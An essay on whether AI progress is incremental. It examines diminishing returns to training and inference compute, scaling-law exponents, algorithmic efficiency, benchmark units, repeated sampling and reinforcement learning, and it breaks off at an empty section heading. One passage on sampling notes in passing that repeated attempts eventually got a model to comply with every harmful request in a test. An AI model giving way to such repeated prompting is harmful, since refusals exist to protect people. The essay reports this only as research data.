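# Diminishing returns to compute and the case for incremental progress in AI

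## The argument and the terms it uses

Progress in artificial intelligence comes broadly from two sources, more computation and better methods for using it. Developers build today's AI systems by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data, and for years they have multiplied the computation in their largest runs while also changing the procedures. "Diminishing returns to compute" is the idea that, if the method stays the same, each additional unit of computation improves the result by less than the one before. A wider argument about the shape of AI progress, and about who will be ahead, starts from that idea.

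1. A fixed method (one program or training recipe that stays the same while its computation grows, along with the model size and data that go with it) yields sublinear returns: doubling the computation less than doubles the output.
2. Sustained progress therefore needs changes of method.
3. Most changes of method are small, and they come from many people.
4. So capability rises gradually, and no small group leaps far ahead of the rest.

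The economist Robin Hanson defends something close to the conclusion, expecting many small innovations from many organisations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that a single project could make a large local jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 blog exchange on the question. Their disagreement bears on when to work on AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson grants that if powerful AI appeared all at once in one place, people could influence it only beforehand and would have to start early. He thinks that scenario unlikely, and expects problems to become visible while there is still time to deal with them.

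### Compute and its returns

Compute is the amount of computation a task uses. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute goes into building a model, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, so its cost recurs with every answer.

A developer can often improve a model's answers by using more compute in either training or inference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) lists how much of each is needed for techniques that improve a model after its main training. In one technique, a second program, called a verifier, rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem and submits the best. Preparing the verifier takes about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each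 answer then takes roughly 200 times as much compute to produce. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, needs about 0.1% extra training compute and no extra compute per answer. Premise 1 therefore contains two claims, one about training and one about inference, and evidence for the first does not necessarily support the second.

Returns to compute can be illustrated with an imaginary program that scores 10 with one unit of compute. Its compute then increases tenfold three times, to 1,000 units.

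| Compute | Score, linear returns | Score, square-root returns | Score, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 40 |

With linear returns, the score grows in proportion to compute. With square-root returns, quadrupling compute doubles the score from any starting point. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so going from 10 to 20 takes ten times the compute and going from 20 to 40 takes a further hundred times. Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in output that follows a one-percent change in input. It is 1 for the linear column and 0.5 for the square-root column. In the logarithmic column, it falls from about 0.43 at the top to about 0.11 at the bottom.

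The square-root and logarithmic columns are both sublinear, so both satisfy premise 1. But the premise means little until someone specifies the unit of output. Raising ten to the power of one-tenth of each score in the logarithmic column gives back the linear column exactly. The same issue arises in published models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, as in the logarithmic column. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a conventional model in which an index of capability is proportional to training compute, as in the linear column. The two could describe the same systems on different scales. Judging whether returns diminish in a way that matters requires an output that people care about for its own sake, such as games won or the share of problems solved.

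The step from premise 1 to premise 2 also has a gap. Diminishing returns slow a method's progress relative to compute, but its progress over time also depends on how fast compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the square-root program in the table would double its score every year and the logarithmic one would gain about 6 points a year, without any new ideas. But five years of such growth would multiply compute by more than a thousand, so premise 2 is strongest where money, chips, electricity or data can no longer keep up.

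### Measuring a better method

The improvement that a better method provides is usually called algorithmic efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a method is more efficient if a developer needs less compute to train or run a model at a given level of performance. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

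Such figures depend heavily on what the researcher counts as method. For the same field, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a doubling about every nine months. One reason it gives for the difference is that its approach also captures improvements in software libraries for running calculations on graphics chips. Estimates for language models have the same problem. Three published estimates put the halving time of compute needs at between six and eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because two concern training a model and the third concerns running one.

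Researchers compare individual changes in method using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps.

1. Train a model the old way with compute *C* and record its performance.
2. Apply the new technique to a model with the same training compute *C*, and record the better performance.
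3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old way would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose the new technique with 10²⁰ FLOP does as well as the old one with 5 × 10²⁰. The gain is 5.

The value of a gain of 5 depends on the returns to compute. In the table above, it would multiply the linear program's score by 5 and the square-root program's by about 2.2, and it would add 7 points to the logarithmic program's score. When returns are flatter, it takes more compute to match a modest improvement, so the improvement looks more impressive when expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. A technique can also have a large gain on one task and none on others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a language model further trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests.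 They warn that a gain of 5 on one test may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. The measure also leaves out the cost of running the model. The verifier from the maths example has a gain above 26, but using it makes each answer about 200 times as expensive.

A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if the method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, *f(C)*, where the new method with compute *C/f(C)* matches the old method with compute *C*. The improvement is scale-dependent if *f* changes with compute, for example from 5 for a small run to 50 for a large one. A developer then has to use more compute to get the full benefit of the new method.

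Premises 1 and 2 rely on a distinction between compute and method, which scale-dependence blurs. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that they infer it from gains in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer technical progress from growth that labour and capital don't explain. This inference goes wrong when a method's value depends on how much compute is used with it. The same paper considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. Even a very good new method would then do nothing for a laboratory with too little compute, and the claim that "sustained progress needs new methods" would be incomplete, because progress would need more compute as well.

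### Three meanings of "incremental"

People who call AI progress incremental may be talking about the size of each invention, the smoothness of capability over time, or the spread of progress across groups. Hanson calls the first lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy if a few large advances supply most of its total value, and not lumpy if many small ones do. The opposite of smoothness is a discontinuity, a jump in performance worth many years of earlier progress. Spread concerns how far the leading group is ahead of the others. Premise 3 is about small inventions by many people, while the conclusion is about smooth capability and a small lead. The argument therefore depends on these occurring together, which they don't have to do.

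Small inventions can produce a sudden jump in performance. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* distinguishes two cases. In one, every small insight makes the system a little better. In the other, most insights make hardly any difference until one of them completes a set, and performance leaps. Hanson gives an example that resembles the second case. In the AI Impacts interview, he attributes the rise of humans to modest improvements over chimpanzees in watching, imitating, fine movement and control of the voice, which together crossed a threshold and made cultural evolution possible. He uses the example to show that no great redesign of the brain was necessary, but it also shows that modest changes can have very large effects once the right ones are combined.

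Capability can improve smoothly even when the inventions behind it are large. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for in language-model training (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to just two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one item at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. But the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at an undemanding level of performance and 29-fold at a stricter one, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017. Developers therefore gained the benefit of one big invention gradually, as their budgets grew year by year. The larger figures are extrapolations from models with fewer than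 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the exact shares could well change. This explanation requires only an advantage that grows with scale, which the direct comparisons do show.

Whether improvements spread to other companies is a separate question from how large or sudden they are. If a company secretly made fifty improvements in a year, each raising its efficiency by 5%, its progress would not be lumpy or sudden, but by the end of the year it would be more than eleven times as efficient as a rival that started level and made no improvements. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows for a milder version of this, in which a frontier company keeps its data, algorithms or firm-specific know-how from reaching the rest of the industry. Large inventions can also spread freely, as the Transformer did after its inventors at Google published it in 2017. In the 2008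 exchange, Hanson listed fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor outruns the others, and "lumpy design" is only one of them. Others include unequal resources, leaks of information, shared standards and legal barriers. So even on Hanson's account, knowing that inventions are small is not enough to tell how large the leader's advantage will be.

### Gradual does not mean slow

None of the three meanings puts a limit on speed. A capability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, and it can do so in weekly steps of about 5.5%. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do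 all of them. People have called that a "slow takeoff". Paul Christiano's proposed test for a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts reports it, is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff can meet this test even if output doubles within a single year soon afterwards.

Hanson's gradualism is of this fast kind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he rejects the scenario in which one small team and its AI system become, within days to months, more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The two positions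 are consistent because his forecast concerns the growth of the economy as a whole.

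## More training compute for an unchanged method

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

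### The scaling law

If developers keep the method the same and train with more and more compute, the loss falls along a curve that fits a simple formula:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove, because a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant *A* sets its size, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it shrinks, so 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by about *α* percent.

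Nobody has proved that the formula must hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes. But its shape fits the data well over the range researchers have tested. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted both a power law like this one and an exponential curve to losses at different model and data sizes. In every case but one, the power law's mean squared error was at least five times smaller, and sometimes a hundred times smaller.

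Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted an early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It had no floor, and its exponent was 0.050. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and separated the effects of model size and data. Researchers call their version the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same work. Gundlach and colleagues give it with these constants:

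loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training takes about *C* = 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows how the best choice reduces the loss formula to one with compute alone. With Hoffmann's constants, the best choice is to increase *N* in proportion to *C*^0.45 and *D* in proportion to *C*^0.55. Both fractions in the loss formula then shrink in proportion to *C*^(−0.154).

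To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times the compute. With an exponent of 0.154, that is about 90 times.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.50 | 2.19 |
| 4.4 × 10²³ | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.125 | 1.82 |

Each step down the table takes 90 times as much compute as the step before and removes half as much loss. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments with a modern Transformer. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss with the table's higher exponent and 19% with the lower one. The lower exponent comes from very small models, so it doesn't mean that returns have worsened since 2022.

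### Why published exponents differ

Published exponents for language models range from about 0.05 to 0.15. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares ten earlier studies and traces the main discrepancy to whether a study includes the floor. Studies that leave it out measure how fast the total loss falls, and nearly all of them get about 0.05. When a study includes it, the exponent describes only the reducible loss, which falls faster in percentage terms. In the table above, increasing compute from 4.9 × 10²¹ to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP halves the reducible loss but lowers the total by only 11%. Fitting Hoffmann's data without a floor also gives an exponent of about 0.05.

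Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it along with the exponent, and each estimate affects the other. For one set of training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074 as the fitted floor rose from nearly 0 to about 1. The exponent also depends on how researchers count compute. Small models use a larger share of their compute on embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, so counting that compute makes the curve look steeper. For the same runs, including it raised the exponent from 0.065 to 0.074.

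Errors in the fitting procedure also cause differences. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for the Chinchilla law, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the result closest to the measured losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published graphs and found that the original search had stopped too early. Rounding had also biased the constants in the body of Hoffmann's paper. The reported uncertainty was so small that it would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. A later reconstruction, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), got a range more than forty times wider for the exponent that divides compute between model size and data,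 although its central value stayed at about 0.5. The "90 times" in the worked example is therefore rough, and with an exponent of 0.14 it would be about 140.

The kind of data can matter more than any of this. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models trained on data from about 200 million biological cells. The exponents were 0.81 for model size and 0.57 for data, which together give about 0.33 for compute, so halving the reducible loss would take only eight times the compute. Even for ordinary text, the fitted floors listed by Gundlach and colleagues range from about 1.7 to 2.0, depending on the dataset and the study.

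The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the numbers. Loss is an average per token, so with longer tokens the model makes fewer but harder predictions, and the loss per token is higher for the same text. If this were the tokenizer's only effect, it would rescale *E* and *A* but not change the exponent.

A formula with a single exponent may also be too simple. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* got a closer fit from a formula with two power-law terms, one with an exponent of about 0.21 that matters most in small runs and another of about 0.03 that matters most in large ones. This formula puts the loss floor at about 0.1, while the single-exponent formula puts it at about 1.0 for the same runs. The measurements are therefore compatible both with a loss that levels off fairly soon and with one that keeps falling slowly for a very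 long time. The largest of these runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in today's largest training runs, which is too little to show which is right.

### Sublinear in what unit?

Few people care about loss for its own sake. An imaginary family of models that follows the scaling law with an exponent of 0.154 can show how the same improvement looks in other units. The models give 100-token answers to questions, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

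*Two AI Metrics Diverged* derives the accuracy of such models from their loss. Ignoring the floor, a model with loss *L* gives the right token a probability of roughly e^(−L). If each token is an independent draw, the model gets all 100 tokens right with probability e^(−100L). The table shows the results for a model family that starts with a reducible loss of 0.04.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Accuracy | Error rate | Strength | Elo | Horizon (tokens) |
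|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2% | 98% | 0.02 | −692 | 17 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.16 | −322 | 35 |
| 8,100 | 0.01 | 37% | 63% | 0.58 | −94 | 69 |
| 730,000 | 0.005 | 61% | 39% | 1.5 | +75 | 139 |
| 66 million | 0.0025 | 78% | 22% | 3.5 | +219 | 277 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.00125 | 88% | 12% | 7.5 | +350 | 555 |

Each row has 90 times the compute of the row above. Accuracy rises by 12 points, then 23, 24, 17 and 10, which makes an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The gains vary because the effect of halving mistakes depends on how many there are per answer. The weakest model makes about four, so nearly every answer is still wrong after they are halved. When a model makes about one mistake per answer, halving them corrects many answers. When mistakes are already rare, there are few wrong answers left to correct. Researchers have found similar S-curves in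 real scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, two broad collections of test questions.

Near the top of the S-curve, gains look larger when measured by error rate than by accuracy. In the last row, accuracy rises by only 10 points, but the error rate roughly halves, from 22% to 12%. Once errors are rare, the error rate is nearly proportional to the reducible loss, so halving it again takes another 90-fold increase in compute.

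The strength and Elo columns use scales from competitive games. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so a player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four. Elo, the rating system in chess, is the same scale in logarithmic form, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in strength. Each question in the table counts as an opponent with strength 1 and an Elo rating of 0, which the model beats by answering correctly. In the last row, strength slightly more than doubles and Elo rises by 131 points.

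*Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites experiments on the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Because Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, strength rose as a power of compute.

The last column is a task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model fails each step with probability *ε*, and any failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a target *q* and taking logarithms gives:

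n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

For small *ε*, ln(1 − ε) is approximately −ε, so *n* is approximately ln(1/q) / ε. The horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error per step. With a success target of 50%, a model that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% of steps has a horizon of 138. A stricter target shortens the horizon, but halving the error still doubles it. At 80%, the same two models have horizons of 22 and 45 steps.

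The horizon doubles in every row of the table and never reaches a ceiling, but its elasticity with respect to compute is only 0.154, so returns are strongly sublinear in this unit too. The choice of unit does affect whether the gains fade. An engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours cares about accuracy, and would notice less and less difference between models as accuracy neared 100%. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task would see the horizon keep doubling.

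### Steady growth despite diminishing returns

Growth in compute can offset sublinear returns. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If the scaling law's exponent is 0.154, a fivefold increase lowers the reducible loss by 22%. Repeated every year, that increase makes the reducible loss fall exponentially and the horizon grow exponentially, by 28% a year, so the horizon doubles every 2.8 years. With an exponent of 0.093, the horizon would double every 4.6 years.

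Measured horizons have grown much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled humans need to complete it. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task that AI systems complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With an exponent of 0.154, growth in pretraining compute would account for between an eighth and a fifth of those doublings. Most of the rest would have to come from other sources, such as better methods or more compute after pretraining.

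This supports premise 2, but the calculation is very simple. It assumes that the error per step falls in line with the pretraining loss, that steps are independent and that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct an error, and a small improvement in that skill could greatly lengthen the horizon.

Progress would be far slower if compute stopped growing. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) considers a developer who wants to lower the loss by 32% when the exponent is 0.048, which takes about 3,000 times the original compute. If the developer can only add the same amount of compute each year, this takes about 3,000 years. If the compute from each unit of energy doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years, and if it doubles every six months, about six. This example leaves out the floor, which Lu restores in the 2026 paper.

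Lu's efficiency gains include better chips, less precise number formats, software and network design. Better chips can make the same learning procedure cheaper to run, so the doublings don't all have to come from new methods in the sense of premise 2. Without these doublings, the cost of training would grow as fast as the compute.

### Capability on a common scale

A single benchmark stops being informative once models approach full marks, so Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty. The method assumes that a model's score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two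 numbers are equal. The table above similarly treats a question as an opponent with an Elo rating.

The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, but its results fit the straight line against the logarithm of compute described earlier. The best models' capability has also risen roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year in the original analysis. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

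*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also links these units to METR's horizons. A one-unit increase goes with a horizon about 40 times as long, so at 0.55 units a year the horizon doubles about every four months. The fit is fairly close, explaining 85% of the variation, but one number can't capture specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would suggest, and worse on one that involves images.

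Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data insight of September 2026. If compute grew fivefold a year over that time, the frontier rose about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This overstates the return to compute alone, since developers were also improving their methods.

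### The claim of an approaching wall

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that larger training runs will soon improve models very little. Shukla draws an S-curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The curve flattens near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that current models are already at about 90% of the best achievable performance on general benchmarks, and that the next generation will be only marginally better.

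The curve mistakenly uses 0.34, the exponent for model size in Hoffmann's formula, as the exponent for compute. The exponent for compute is 0.154, well outside Shukla's uncertainty range of 0.26 to 0.42. A larger exponent compresses the S-curve into a narrower range of compute. With the smaller exponent, each improvement takes more compute, but the curve also flattens later.

A curve of test scores would flatten in any case, since no score can exceed 100%. Shukla presents the step from 90% to 95% as a poor return because it takes more than five times the compute to gain five points. But that step also halves the errors, which should take about 90 times the compute by Hoffmann's exponent. Errors therefore fall faster with compute on Shukla's curve than under the scaling law it is meant to follow.

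An older forecast by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows a similar pattern for computer programs written by AI. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, these figures imply exponents between about 0.10 and 0.15, in line with the scaling laws for loss. But the record scores were already higher than the projection for $1 trillion, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The forecast therefore described a fixed method reasonably well but was a poor guide to what AI could do.

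Results from 2026 are strong evidence against a general wall. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same pace as before. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose even faster. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the test.

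These results don't refute the narrower claim that pretraining compute alone brings diminishing returns, because the new models were all trained with changed methods. Shukla expected further gains from better post-training and more thinking time. The evidence fits both premise 1 and rapid progress in the field, as we would expect from the incremental argument if methods keep improving.

### Limits from data and cost

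Data could limit pretraining before the irreducible loss does. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and can't get more. In Hoffmann's formula, the data term is then fixed at 0.094, so even an infinitely large model could not bring the reducible loss below that. Ten times the data would lower this limit only to 0.049.

So far, data has kept pace with compute. If model size and data grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a fivefold yearly increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much data each year. Bengio and colleagues report that data has grown about 2.5 times a year. They consider continued exponential growth in the main inputs technically feasible until around 2030, when the largest runs could use about 3,000 times today's compute. With an exponent of 0.154, that would remove about 71% of the remaining reducible loss. But experts disagree about whether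 a shortage of energy or high-quality data will force developers to change their approach.

Cost may become a problem sooner. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. At constant prices, 90 times the compute of a $500 million run would cost $45 billion, and 1,700 times would cost $850 billion. Cheaper computing would reduce these costs, but investors would still need to believe that a model with a lower loss will earn the money back.

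Whether more training compute is worth the expense depends on revenue. A small improvement in loss could be worth a great deal if it makes a model reliable enough for a new kind of work, and almost nothing if customers are already satisfied. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the rising spending. If that changes, Bengio and colleagues expect companies to cut their investment. The fivefold annual growth in compute would then slow, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

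## More reinforcement learning, sampling and reasoning time

Besides pretraining a model, developers can use compute to train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. They can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute on each question, either by sampling many separate attempts and submitting one that passes a check, or by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. All three have diminishing returns, but for different reasons, and changes in method have altered the returns a great deal.

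### Many attempts and a checker

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in software projects, the share one model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

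For most tasks and models, the pass rate roughly followed this formula:

log(pass rate) ≈ a × k^b

*k* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are negative constants. With one attempt, the pass rate is e^a. As *k* grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. The table shows an invented example with *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.3.

| Attempts | Log of pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
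| 1 | −2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | −1.00 | 37% |
| 100 | −0.50 | 61% |
| 1,000 | −0.25 | 78% |
| 10,000 | −0.13 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the logarithm. The first nine extra attempts add 23 percentage points, and the last 9,000 add only 10. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that a formula of the same form relates accuracy to pretraining compute, which is why the percentages here match those in the earlier accuracy table.

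The curve fits less closely than it does for pretraining, and one model's results on a set of formal proofs clearly departed from it. Sampling also can't help if the model has almost no chance of finding a solution. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of a set of programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

Where sampling does work, it can be cheaper than using a better model. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

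These pass rates assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt. A program can do this for formal proofs, and software tests do it fairly well for code. Ordinary maths problems have no such checker. On a set of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues had to choose an answer without knowing the solution, their best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Majority voting submits the most common answer, so it doesn't choose a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. A reward model, a second model trained to score answers, also failed to pick out the rare correct ones.

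Even software tests are sometimes wrong. For 35 of 122 contest problems with known solutions, supposedly correct solutions failed the problem's own tests. A better checker would improve results from the same model and number of attempts, so the return to sampling depends partly on method.

### Why hard problems flatten the curve

The formula describes an average over many problems. On any one problem, extra attempts help much more than the average suggests. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. A problem with a 10% chance of success per attempt has only a 0.5% chance of remaining unsolved after 50 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it takes about 5,300 attempts to reach that same 0.5%.

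*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed how exponential curves for single problems combine into a much flatter curve for a whole test. The model soon solves the easy problems, and after that nearly all the failures come from very hard ones. If the problems' chances of success per attempt, *p*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten times the attempts leaves about a tenth of the failures. The exponent of −0.3 in the table requires many more very hard problems, with the number of problems at each *p* rising in proportion to p^(−0.7) as *p* approaches zero.

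Data from maths problems and from attempts to make models comply with harmful requests both fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B is an exception that also supports it. The model eventually complied with every harmful request, so there were no extremely hard cases, and failures fell faster than any power law. The rate of diminishing returns therefore depends partly on the test. The same model's failures would fall faster on a test whose problems were all about equally hard.

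### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so its cost is a training cost. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) studying how its returns change with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. They fitted this curve to the pass rate on problems that they had kept out of the training:

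R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling and *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *C_mid* is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The pass rate follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and *B* is 2. The pass rate is 40% at *C_mid* and 59.6% at ten times that compute. Another tenfold increase would close 99% of the remaining gap of 0.4 percentage points. The fitted *B* for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend was about 2 in one comparison. With a fixed reinforcement learning recipe, the pass rate therefore rises quickly for a while and then almost stops rising, whereas pretraining loss keeps falling slowly over a huge range of compute.

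For the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000.

Several choices moved the ceiling:

- Changing the loss function, the rule that turns scored attempts into adjustments of the model, raised it by a large margin.
- Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%.
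- Larger batches, meaning more attempts per adjustment, raised it but slowed early progress.
- Longer reasoning during training had the same two effects.
- A much larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Other choices mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale the scores, and how to schedule work so that fewer chips sit idle.

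The division is not clean, because a component's effect depends on what else is in the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues took their finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings. Using more precise numbers had helped a lot in the early tests, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in these later ones.

These results support premise 2 more strongly than the pretraining curves do, because near the ceiling even a hundred times the compute gains almost nothing. But some of the changes that raise the ceiling, such as a larger model and longer reasoning, are ways of using more compute. The recipe also fits premise 3 well, because Khatri and colleagues built it entirely from existing techniques, most of which made only a modest difference on their own. It is unclear how far the results carry over to the largest models, because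 the researchers mainly studied maths and leading companies rarely publish their own curves.

### What the move to reasoning models was worth

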